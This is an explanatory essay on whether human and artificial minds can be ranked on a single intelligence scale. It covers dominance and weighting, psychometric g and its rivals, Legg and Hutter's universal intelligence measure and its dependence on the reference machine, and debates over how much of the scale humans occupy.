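# Is intelligence a single scale? Comparing human and artificial minds

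## What ranking minds on one line would require

People who discuss artificial intelligence (AI) often describe a system as below, at or above human level. This treats intelligence as something like height, where every mind has some amount and, of any two minds, either one has more or both have the same. An ordering like this, in which every pair of minds can be compared, is a *single scale*. Different people can measure height with a tape measure and get the same answer, but nobody has an agreed instrument for measuring minds in general, and researchers dispute whether there could be one.

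### Where the line appears

The best-known picture of the line comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the risks of very capable AI widely known. The writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, describes the book's graph as running from a small animal at the low end to a genius at the high end, and clearly implying that the line continues past the genius. Kelly compares this scale to sound levels in decibels and thinks the picture is a myth. In a TED talk excerpted by CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Bostrom describes AI starting at zero and reaching the level of a mouse after years of hard work. It takes many more years to reach a chimpanzee's level and still more to reach the "village idiot", then passes the physicist Ed Witten a few moments later.

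The terms narrow AI, human-level AI and superintelligence also mark successive points on the same line. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call the idea behind this sequence the linear model and trace it through several authors. Narrow AI, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, does one job or a few. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system of roughly human ability across many fields. Google DeepMind described it in 2025 as "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Superintelligence, in Bostrom's definition, "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

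Deep Blue, a narrow AI, beat the world chess champion but still sits below an ordinary person on the line, because the person can do so many other things. That placement may well be right, but it depends on judging that breadth counts for more than excelling at one game. Vincent Müller, in the 2020 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, wrote that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to take intelligent agents to be "totally-ordered" in the mathematical sense, and that neither discusses intelligence at any length.

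### Three questions in one

"Do all minds fit on one line?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether members of a single population who do well on one test tend to do well on others. If a thousand adults, or a hundred language models, take the same set of tests and this pattern holds, a single number can summarise much of how they differ. Statistical analysis of their scores can answer this question.

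A number that ranks human adults well might also rank an octopus or a chess program, or it might be meaningless for them. People easily overlook this distinction when they use IQ. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and that this does not establish human-level AGI. They allow that, in people, solving such puzzles may go along with a wider set of abilities. But a system that solves the puzzles by other means need not have those abilities.

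If a machine were better than people at everything, it would be smarter than humans however many dimensions intelligence had. So Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept does not follow from the claim that intelligence has more than one dimension. Kelly also says that no one machine will outdo people at everything, but that is a prediction, and it could turn out false even if intelligence has many dimensions.

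### Profiles, dominance and weights

A mind's *capability profile* is the list of its scores on many tasks, before anyone averages them. For AI systems, these scores mostly come from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test problems in areas such as mathematics or programming. A benchmark score is often the percentage of problems the system gets right.

Suppose three systems are each scored from 0 to 10 on two tasks. System A scores 9 on the first task and 2 on the second, B scores 5 on both, and C scores 4 on both. One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. B dominates C because it is better at both tasks. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A is better at the first task and B is better at the second. The same is true of A and C.

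Dominance therefore gives a *partial order*. If X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z, but some pairs remain unranked. A *total order* ranks every pair. Strictly, it allows ties only between identical items, so minds that tie would have to share a position on the line.

To turn the partial order into a ranking of all three systems, someone has to decide how much each task counts. With equal weights, A gets 5.5, B gets 5 and C gets 4, so A comes first. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, A falls to 4.1 and B comes first with 5. If the first task has weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*, A's total is 9*w* + 2(1 − *w*), or 2 + 7*w*. B's total is 5 and C's is 4 whatever the weights, so B always ranks above C. A comes first if *w* is above 3/7 (about 0.43) and last if it is below 2/7 (about 0.29).

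The six scores don't determine the right *w*, and a weighted sum is not the only way to combine them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider a formula in which gross incompetence at an important task lowers the whole score. The extreme version ranks each system by its worst result, which puts A last. A single ranking therefore needs weights or some other rule for combining scores. The dispute is over whether any such rule is non-arbitrary, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think none is.

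Dominance alone, which ranks one mind above another only if it does at least as well on every task, might avoid the problem when there are just two tasks. With two thousand, one exception is enough to prevent a ranking, and exceptions are easy to find. Kelly credits the squirrel with remembering the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, and if he is right, no person outranks it by strict dominance. Such exceptions are presumably why definitions of superintelligence have a qualifier like "virtually all".

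Müller's criticism fits Bostrom's chart better than it fits his definition. A system that beats people in virtually all domains comes close to dominating them, so almost any sensible weights would put it ahead. Bostrom made a similar claim in 2014 when he said that the best AI was far below people "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability", meaning that all reasonable weightings agree. The problem arises in the middle of the sequence, where a system that is very strong at some tasks and weak at others is at "approximate parity" with people only under particular weights. DeepMind's "most cognitive tasks" has the same problem, because counting tasks gives each entry on the list equal weight, and splitting one entry into five changes the count.

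In a partial order, one mind can also come to surpass another without ever matching it. On a line, anything that climbs smoothly from below human level to above it must equal human level at some point. But if A's second score rises gradually from 2 to 6, A goes from being incomparable with B to dominating it without ever having a profile like B's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a related warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider that people who wait for AI to act just like us, as a sign that superintelligence is near, might be caught off guard.

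### Order, distance and "twice as smart"

Bostrom's chart has distances on it as well as an order, and these need more than weights. Temperature shows the difference.

"Cold, cool, warm, hot" is an *ordinal* scale, which gives only the order. Celsius is an *interval* scale, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the Celsius zero is just the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 50 and 68. The kelvin scale is a *ratio* scale because it starts from absolute zero, so "twice as hot" has a meaning on it. In kelvins, 20 °C is less than 4 percent above 10 °C.

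Much of the argument over Bostrom's chart is about the intervals between minds. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew an earlier version, described in his *My Childhood Role Model*, that puts a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a line running far to the right. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far to the right. They disagreed about the intervals, not the order. Bostrom sided with Yudkowsky. According to *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of Bostrom's book, Bostrom holds that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is likely to be smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

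The spacing matters because people base forecasts on it. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates this with hypothetical dates. If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimp in 2030, one might expect it to match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. But if the human range is tiny compared with the gaps between mouse, chimp and human, AI might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

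Yudkowsky spaces minds by brain design. He puts Einstein and the village idiot close together because their brains have the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a hippocampus, and differ by minor adjustments. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* accepts that human brains are very similar but rejects the inference that AI must therefore cross the human range very quickly. The objection looks sound, because minds can be close in design and far apart in performance. Two computer programs can differ by a single character, yet one runs and the other crashes. A chart that spaces minds by design therefore does not show how far apart they are in ability, or how much work it takes to get from one to the next.

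Claims that intelligence is "doubling" require a ratio scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that an exponential curve of intelligence over time needs at least a linear ordering on its vertical axis. An ordering alone is not enough, because the spacing between its ranks can be changed to give the curve any rising shape. Kelly looked for evidence of exponential growth in intelligence, and the experts he asked agreed that they had no metric for it. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of the forms of superintelligence Bostrom distinguishes, notes that a person running at ten times the speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit faster than one. It is not obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of thinking by ten.

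Weighted sums also depend on the type of scale. Suppose the scores on the first task are only ordinal, so A's 9 means only that A did better than B, which scored 5. Replacing the 9 with a 6 would preserve that order, but with equal weights it would lower A's weighted sum from 5.5 to 4 and move A from first place to a tie for last, although no system has changed. B would still dominate C, because dominance depends only on the order on each task. Whether equal differences in benchmark scores represent equal improvements is an open question, and a gain from 50 to 60 percent need not equal one from 85 to 95.

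### When test scores move together

The weights might also come from the data, starting with *correlation*, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if plotting one set against the other gives a rising straight line, near 0 if the plot shows no straight-line trend, and negative if one set tends to fall as the other rises. Here are invented scores for five people on three tests.

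| Person | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2.9 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.7 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 2 | −0.6 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2.9 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2.3 |

Vocabulary correlates 0.8 with both arithmetic and puzzles, and arithmetic correlates 0.7 with puzzles. Tests whose correlations are all positive, like these, form a *positive manifold*, which psychologists have long reported in human test results.

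The last column holds the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between these people. (By convention, the squares of the weights add up to 1.) The weights are 0.59, 0.57 and 0.57, applied to each person's distance from the average of 3, and the column captures about 84 percent of the variation in the table. It also ranks S above T, who cannot be ranked against each other by dominance.

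The *general factor*, or *g*, is a single variable that summarises what the tests share. It is similar to the first principal component, except that psychologists separate out whatever is specific to each test when they estimate *g*. Neither *g* nor the first principal component is evidence of a single cause. The first principal component will have positive weights on every test whenever all the correlations are positive, and one underlying faculty, good schooling or good health could each produce such correlations.

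Nobody chose the weights 0.59 and 0.57, which makes them a serious candidate for non-arbitrary weights, but they depend on which tests and people were chosen. Adding nine more arithmetic tests will tilt the component towards arithmetic. The weights also work badly for a pocket calculator that scores 5 in arithmetic and 0 on the other two tests. They give it −2.3, between P and Q. A person at that point would be expected to score between 1 and 2 on every test, but none of the calculator's scores is in that range. The component summarises the five people well but gives almost no information about the calculator.

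One position is that intelligence is a single quantity that every mind has to some degree, so a good enough measure could rank them. A second is that intelligence is many quantities, and no way of adding them up is fairer than all the others. A third is that there is no exact scale, but one mind can still be more capable than another overall, by enough to matter.

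## The case for one scale

People who think intelligence is a single quantity can point to more than a century of test results, which show that one number captures a lot of how people differ. They can also point to a formula, published in 2007, that is meant to do the same for every possible mind without taking people as the standard. It assigns a number to any agent, from one that acts at random to a theoretically perfect reasoner.

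### What tests on people show

The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects seemed unrelated. He attributed this to a single general ability, *g*. On his account, every test score has a part that comes from *g* and a part that is specific to the test. A test's *loading* is its correlation with *g*. If two tests share only *g*, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. Spearman had trouble defining *g*, but according to Science News' *Essence of g*, he considered it more than a statistic and connected it with "mental energy".

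Psychologists have since found the same pattern across many populations and kinds of test. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which compares human test scores with AI benchmark scores, Krakauer (2026) says that the first principal component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation between people. The rest reflects narrower abilities, quirks of individual tests and measurement error, so two people with the same overall score can have quite different profiles.

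The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and in 1993 arranged the results in a hierarchy. Narrow abilities, such as spelling, are at the bottom. The next level contains broad abilities, including *fluid reasoning* (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and *crystallised knowledge* (the ability to use what one has learned). The broad abilities also correlate with one another, so Carroll put *g* at the top. In this hierarchy, a person can be better with words than with shapes and still rank above or below someone else overall.

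*g* is also more than skill at taking tests. Krakauer describes it as a strong predictor of educational attainment, health, and job performance across many occupations.

But the weights that define *g* depend on the tests. If every battery of tests gave a different *g*, none would have much claim to be general. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) report that the psychologists Raymond Cattell and John Horn argued against general intelligence mainly because they expected *g* to differ from battery to battery.

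Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, tested whether different sets of tests produce the same general factor. They studied 436 adults, who were twins raised apart and their spouses and relatives. Each person took three batteries, 42 tests in all, developed by different groups of psychologists with different ideas about human ability. One had fourteen short tests, including anagrams and mechanical problems. Another gave more weight to spatial tasks, such as working out what a folded sheet of paper looks like when opened. The third was the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test. The researchers extracted a general factor from each battery separately, and the three factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

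The batteries agreed much less at the middle level of the hierarchy. One produced numerical and verbal factors but no separate spatial one, while another produced a spatial factor but no clearly verbal one. Even so, their general factors were almost identical. *Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated the finding with five batteries, and Krakauer puts the usual correlation between general factors above 0.95.

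For human adults, then, the choice of tests matters little as long as each battery is broad, which makes the weights much less arbitrary.

### A general factor without a general ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson objected that positive correlations between test scores do not require a general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small elements whose strengths are unrelated. One test draws on 400 of them at random and another on 500, and a person's score on each test is the sum of the strengths of the elements it uses. The second test uses half of all the elements, so it will include about 200 of the 400 in the first, and this overlap makes the scores correlate.

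If the strength of each element has a variance of 1 across people, the test scores have variances of 400 and 500, and their covariance is 200, the number of shared elements. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

200 / √(400 × 500) ≈ 0.45

More generally, if the tests draw on proportions *p* and *q* of the elements, they correlate at √(*pq*). In this example the correlation is √(0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.45, even though nobody has any general ability.

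Since √(*pq*) equals √*p* × √*q*, the result is the product of two loadings, 0.63 and 0.71, which is exactly the form Spearman predicted. A third test that draws on 60 percent of the elements will correlate at 0.49 with the first and 0.55 with the second, as if it had a loading of 0.77 on a real general ability. If ten tests each draw on half the elements, every pair will correlate at about 0.5, and the first principal component will capture 55 percent of the variation, which is within the range psychologists usually find.

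Thomson's model also reproduces the result of Johnson and colleagues. In his model, tests from different batteries overlap in the same way as tests from one battery, so general factors from separate batteries should match almost perfectly. The match is strong evidence that *g* does not depend on a particular set of tests, but it does not help us choose between Spearman's account and Thomson's.

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, *mutualism*, in which abilities help one another grow. Someone with a large vocabulary can follow lessons more easily, and someone who reasons well can work out what new words mean. In a simple version, each person has unrelated endowments for vocabulary (*a*) and reasoning (*b*), and each ability ends up at its own endowment plus a quarter of the other ability's level. Vocabulary is then proportional to *a* + 0.25*b* and reasoning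 to *b* + 0.25*a*. If the two endowments vary equally, the abilities correlate at 0.5/1.0625, or about 0.47, even though the endowments do not correlate at all.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's *process overlap theory*, from 2016, is closer to Thomson's theory, but the overlap is not random. Many different tests need attention and working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Far fewer require, say, rotating a mental image. A person with poor working memory will therefore do worse on most tests in a battery, while someone poor at mental rotation will do worse on only a few.

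All these theories accept *g* as a statistic and deny that it is a single ability. Krakauer cites a description of *g* as an index that summarises a system without causing it. A stock-market index, for example, goes up when most share prices go up, but it does not make them go up.

Those who think *g* is a real cause reply that it has biological roots. Dozens of family, twin and adoption studies have found that *g* is substantially heritable (Haworth, 2009). The psychologist Arthur Jensen identified *g* with the speed or efficiency of neural processing, and others have identified it with a network in the parietal and frontal lobes. The heritability studies are good evidence that schooling alone does not produce *g*, but they do not show that it has one cause. If each of Thomson's 1,000 elements were heritable, their total would be too.

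Fluid reasoning provides a better argument for a single cause. *More than "just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study in which the fluid reasoning factor was statistically indistinguishable from *g*. If the two are the same, *g* is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, which is close to what many people mean by intelligence.

The individual tests with the highest loadings on *g* are usually tests of vocabulary and knowledge. This was true of both test batteries in Kaufman (2012), which used data on about 7,500 children and adolescents. If *g* is the ability to solve puzzles, it is not obvious why vocabulary should be a better sign of it than puzzle-solving. Cattell's answer was that people use their reasoning ability to learn, so their knowledge shows how well they have reasoned over the years. But Sarraf and colleagues point out that perhaps the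 most thorough test of this idea, from 2004, did not support it.

They propose that there are two general factors. One is a real cause that lies behind fluid reasoning, and the other is an index that sums up the many processes involved in acquiring knowledge. They pooled four genetic studies and found signs of the second factor, though they call it weak. The proposal is new and contested. They also concede a good deal to the critics by treating part of the general factor as an index.

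The dispute matters less for ranking people than for comparing them with other minds. A score that adds up 1,000 elements still ranks everyone who has those elements, and it can be useful without measuring a single cause. If *g* is one capacity, a machine might have more or less of it, but if *g* is a total over the elements of human minds, it may have no meaning for a machine with different elements.

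### A formula for any agent

An IQ score gives a person's standing relative to other people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter thought a relative measure unsuitable for machines, because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the comparison group would change whenever the technology improved. They wanted an absolute measure. They condensed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and other experts into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

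To make this precise, they treat every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads, keeping the coins if it guesses correctly. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent gets rewards instead of instructions because the experimenter can't rely on a rat or an arbitrary program to understand what they want.

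The *universal intelligence* of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment whose rules a computer could carry out and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
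- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A long random string usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, and each extra bit of complexity halves it.
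- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. IQ tests already reward this preference. The obvious next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but a polynomial can give the same four numbers and then 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because it continues the simpler pattern.

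Legg and Hutter also imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player gets a note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player will say yes, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards, on average, the choice that made sense given what the player knew, so they do not want to count this survival as intelligence.

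An example with three environments shows how the formula works. In the first, the agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous action. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and get a larger one on the way down. The third is chess. Legg and Hutter discuss all three, but the rewards and program lengths below are invented, and the highest possible total reward in each environment is set to 1. One agent is a general learner that has never won at chess, and the other is a chess program.

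| Environment | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward | Bits and weight, machine 1 | Bits and weight, machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating actions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 5 bits, 1/32 |
| Slide | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 6 bits, 1/64 |
| Chess | 0 | 1 | 6 bits, 1/64 | 1 bit, 1/2 |

With the weights for machine 1, the learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0, which is 0.325. The chess program scores 0.1/4 + 0.1/8 + 1/64, or about 0.053. Its perfect result at chess adds less to its score than its poor result at alternating actions, because chess has a weight of only 1/64.

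Legg and Hutter reach a similar verdict on Deep Blue, placing it below a very basic agent that records which actions brought rewards after each observation and usually repeats the best one. An agent that also remembers the previous step scores higher, because it can learn to alternate its actions. One that plans two steps ahead scores higher again, because it can learn to climb the slide. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always picks the action with the greatest expected future reward, scores highest. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but the formula gives both it and the basic agents a score, which Legg and Hutter say allows direct comparisons "on a single scale".

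They are much less sure where people belong on it. They suggest that the human brain may be so specialised for processing human sensory input that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate the answer directly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. In principle, one could generate random environments, test an agent in each and weight the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on approximating the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

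The weights are also disputable. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Chess takes 6 bits in the table, but a real description of it would probably take thousands. Even at 1,000 bits, its weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, so a single task as complicated as practising law would hardly affect the score.

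*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal does seem to have a gap, because Occam's razor is advice about which hypothesis to believe when several fit the evidence. Someone could follow it and still think a measure of intelligence should give more weight to hard problems, or to the problems agents actually meet.

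### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, the language is a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter call the one they use to measure complexity the *reference machine*. If chess is built into the reference machine as a basic command, the shortest program for chess will be very short.

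Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translator program, so changing the machine adds at most the length of the translator to each complexity. The formula uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million, even though mathematicians often treat such constants as unimportant.

The last column of the table shows the effect of using Machine 2, which has chess built in and needs longer programs for the other two environments. The agents are the same, but the learner's score falls to about 0.04 and the chess program's rises to about 0.50, which reverses their order.

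In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts it arbitrarily close to the maximum score. Other reference machines put AIXI close to the bottom. Hutter had helped devise universal intelligence, and he and Leike concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Part of the proof is simple. The theory requires every environment to have a weight above zero but does not specify the amount, so one can put 99.9 percent of the weight on a single environment and divide the rest among all the others. Suppose the agent has two possible first actions in this favoured environment, and one brings full reward for ever while the other brings none. Every agent will score either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. A program that always takes the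 rewarded action will beat a careful learner that starts with the other one.

Dominance, which needs no weights, cannot rank the agents either. Leike and Hutter show that when the tasks include all computable environments, no agent dominates any other. If two agents ever act differently, some environment gives full reward for the first agent's choice and nothing for the second's, and another does the reverse. The ranking therefore depends entirely on the weights.

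Legg and Hutter had anticipated some of this. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and they expected that switching between them would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. They also thought that the choice among natural machines had little effect on the order of their basic agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their own rigged machines are unnatural, but "natural" is difficult to define.

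In 2010 Markus Müller tried to base the choice of machine on the machines themselves, by giving more weight to those that others could imitate with short translators. This required a stable distribution of weights, and he found that none exists. Another option is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. Averaging over all the machines doesn't help either. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), mixing all universal machines gives the same class of weightings as choosing among single machines, so the choice of machine becomes a choice of how to mix them.

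*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) proposes that a good machine should give two agents equal and opposite scores if one pursues rewards exactly as the other pursues punishments. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) offers some support for this kind of symmetry but calls intrinsically desirable properties of a machine "elusive". Many different machines also meet the condition. One could give chess a large weight, as long as it gave the same weight to a version of chess with the rewards reversed.

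The 2021 paper also suggests that dependence on the machine could be an advantage. There may be many kinds of intelligence, and one could measure chess intelligence, for example, by choosing a machine on which chess-related environments are easy to program. This makes the formula more useful, but it gives up the single scale, because each machine produces its own scale.

Legg and Hutter's reply is most convincing for extreme comparisons. AIXI should score higher than a random agent on any ordinary reference machine, so the choice of machine hardly matters there. It is much less clear that ordinary machines would all give the same ranking of a person and an AI system that are each better at different things. Legg and Hutter offer an expectation about such cases but do not prove it.

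### How much of the line people take up

Even if intelligence is a single scale, people might occupy only a short stretch of it, as in Yudkowsky's diagram, which places the village idiot close to Einstein. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, argued in 2017 that the gap between a mouse and a chimp seems enormous and the gap between an average person and Einstein trivial, whether one counts neurons, differences in brain structure or the evolutionary work involved.

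In a 2015 piece for AI Impacts, Katja Grace objected that similar brains need not mean AI will cross this stretch quickly. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look nearly identical, though some can do hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. A hobbyist whose homemade car is slightly slower than the slowest of them might reason that, since the rocket cars are so alike, the homemade one will soon be among the fastest. But a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank, which someone could repair in an afternoon because nearly all the design work for a fast car is already done. The homemade car has none of that design work in it, which Grace estimates took about two centuries.

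In the same way, the most able people may be better-working copies of a design that everyone shares. Grace suggests that harmful mutations might cause much of the variation in human intelligence. New ones appear in every generation and natural selection removes them, and this balance would produce a range of ability even if the design were very hard to improve. She adds that a dead person's brain can look very much like a living person's. AI systems became more capable than a dead person long ago, and nobody took that as a sign that they would soon overtake living people.

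A reader asked Grace whether computers might also improve quickly by becoming less faulty copies of their own design. She answered that the best existing AI system is by definition the best that people have built, and that it would be strange to have a much better design but only broken copies of it.

Grace's argument does not show that progress across the human range will be slow, so Alexander turned to her historical data for evidence. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved fairly gradually until AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Alexander had previously used Go as an example of a sudden jump, but he found the broader record very convincing. However, these figures measure how many years of work it took to cross the human range in particular games, and crossing it could take more or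 less time in another field.

Alexander thought mutations might explain why people differ, but he still wondered how those differences could be large compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person. One possibility he considered was that the human range really is long. On an imaginary "zoological IQ" scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to get from zero to the chimp's score and continued at the same pace, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's, and it would spend most of that time within the human range.

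The evidence he found for this was thin. The *encephalisation quotient*, which compares brain size with body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimp to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). The numbers do not show which comparison is right for intelligence. Alexander also cited a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That range of 450 is not far short of the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimp's, which is at least 550. But he called brain size a very weak proxy and noted that most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without making it smaller.

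Another possibility was that chess makes poor use of the human brain. Alexander compared a chess player to a child whose powerful gaming computer is locked to run only the building game Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. The calculator will be slow however fast the computer is. People might differ greatly at chess because some can use more of the brain's underlying power. But he thought driving should suit the brain much better, and his impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers.

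He also considered whether those cars were at a human level only on average. They reacted faster than people and did not get lost, but they coped worse with ice or an animal running into the road. Alexander accepted that this was true of many systems but was surprised that the strengths and weaknesses so often averaged out to something within the human range. Some readers answered that people compare humans with computers only at tasks where both have a chance. Others pointed out that this does not explain why programs take so long to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. Uneven ability might explain part of the delay, since a program far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others can stay near the human average for years without performing like any particular person.

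## The case for many separate abilities

Critics of the single scale think a mind has many abilities that can vary separately, and that any overall score depends on someone's choice of which abilities to count. For example, a self-driving car that reacts faster than any person but copes worse with ice is hard to rank against a human driver.

### Kelly's case against the ladder

In a 2017 essay in The Technium, Kevin Kelly compares the idea of a single scale of intelligence, running from mouse to genius, with an old picture of evolution as a ladder that rises from fish through reptiles and mammals to people, each more evolved than the last. Kelly calls the ladder unscientific because every species alive today comes from an unbroken chain of three billion years of successful reproduction, so cockroaches and bacteria are as evolved as people.

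This comparison proves little about intelligence, because all living species have equally long evolutionary histories and can still be ranked by weight. Kelly's challenge about measurement is stronger. He argues that if intelligence had one dimension, it should be possible to rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, and he knows of no evidence for such a ranking.

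Kelly prefers to describe a mind as a mixture of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, each with its own continuum. He expects AI to add new kinds. Inventors of flying machines took inspiration from flapping wings but ended up with propellers and fixed wings, a way of flying that no animal uses. Kelly thinks AI will likewise turn out to be "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

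Kelly's argument that "smarter than humans" is meaningless also depends on his prediction that no machine will outdo people at everything. He bases this prediction on an engineering maxim: "You cannot optimize every dimension." A Swiss Army knife, for example, does many jobs, but none of them very well. He adds that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outdo people at running, lifting and precise cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

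Trade-offs mostly constrain designs that use the same technology and resources. A cheap phone today takes better photographs than an early digital camera and does sums faster than an early mainframe, even though a dedicated modern camera would take better photographs than the phone. Similarly, an AI system could be worse at each task than an AI system specialised for it, and still beat people at all of them.

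### Why the weights may have no right answer

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful argument. They define intelligence, much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Even a very simple system that uses information will succeed somewhere, and no finite system will succeed everywhere, so generality is a matter of degree.

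A system can also be good at one kind of goal in one kind of environment and bad at another. Since there are many kinds of goals and environments, intelligence has many dimensions.

To turn these into one number, someone has to sort goals and environments into types, weight each type, score the system on each and combine the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no uniquely correct way to sort or weight the types. Finding one's way around a city could count as one task or fifty. If Model X gives a system an intelligence level of 3.56, they say, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They conclude that any single number is arbitrary.

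Vision is hard to fit into a single measure of intelligence. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers learned when they tried to reproduce it. A measure that excludes vision leaves out a large part of what most people's brains do and of what AI researchers have worked on, but if vision is included, it is unclear how much weight it should get relative to verbal puzzles.

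Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using people as the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they spell badly, so one could ask why AI researchers don't aim for ape level. People have small working memories and do arithmetic slowly, and in the deep sea or interstellar space almost all their plans would fail at once. Calling a language model unintelligent because its server is in a desert without power would be like a dolphin blaming people for being bad at echolocation.

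The claim about weights has good support, because Legg and Hutter began with nearly the same definition and their ranking still depended on the choice of reference machine. But whether Model Y will give a very different result depends partly on how strongly abilities correlate. When they correlate strongly, different weights produce nearly the same order, and different batteries of human tests do agree closely. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept the general point, saying that a single number discards a huge amount of information *to the extent that* the correlations are weak. Their argument is therefore much stronger for comparing a person with an octopus or a chess program than for comparing two people.

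### Strange minds and savant systems

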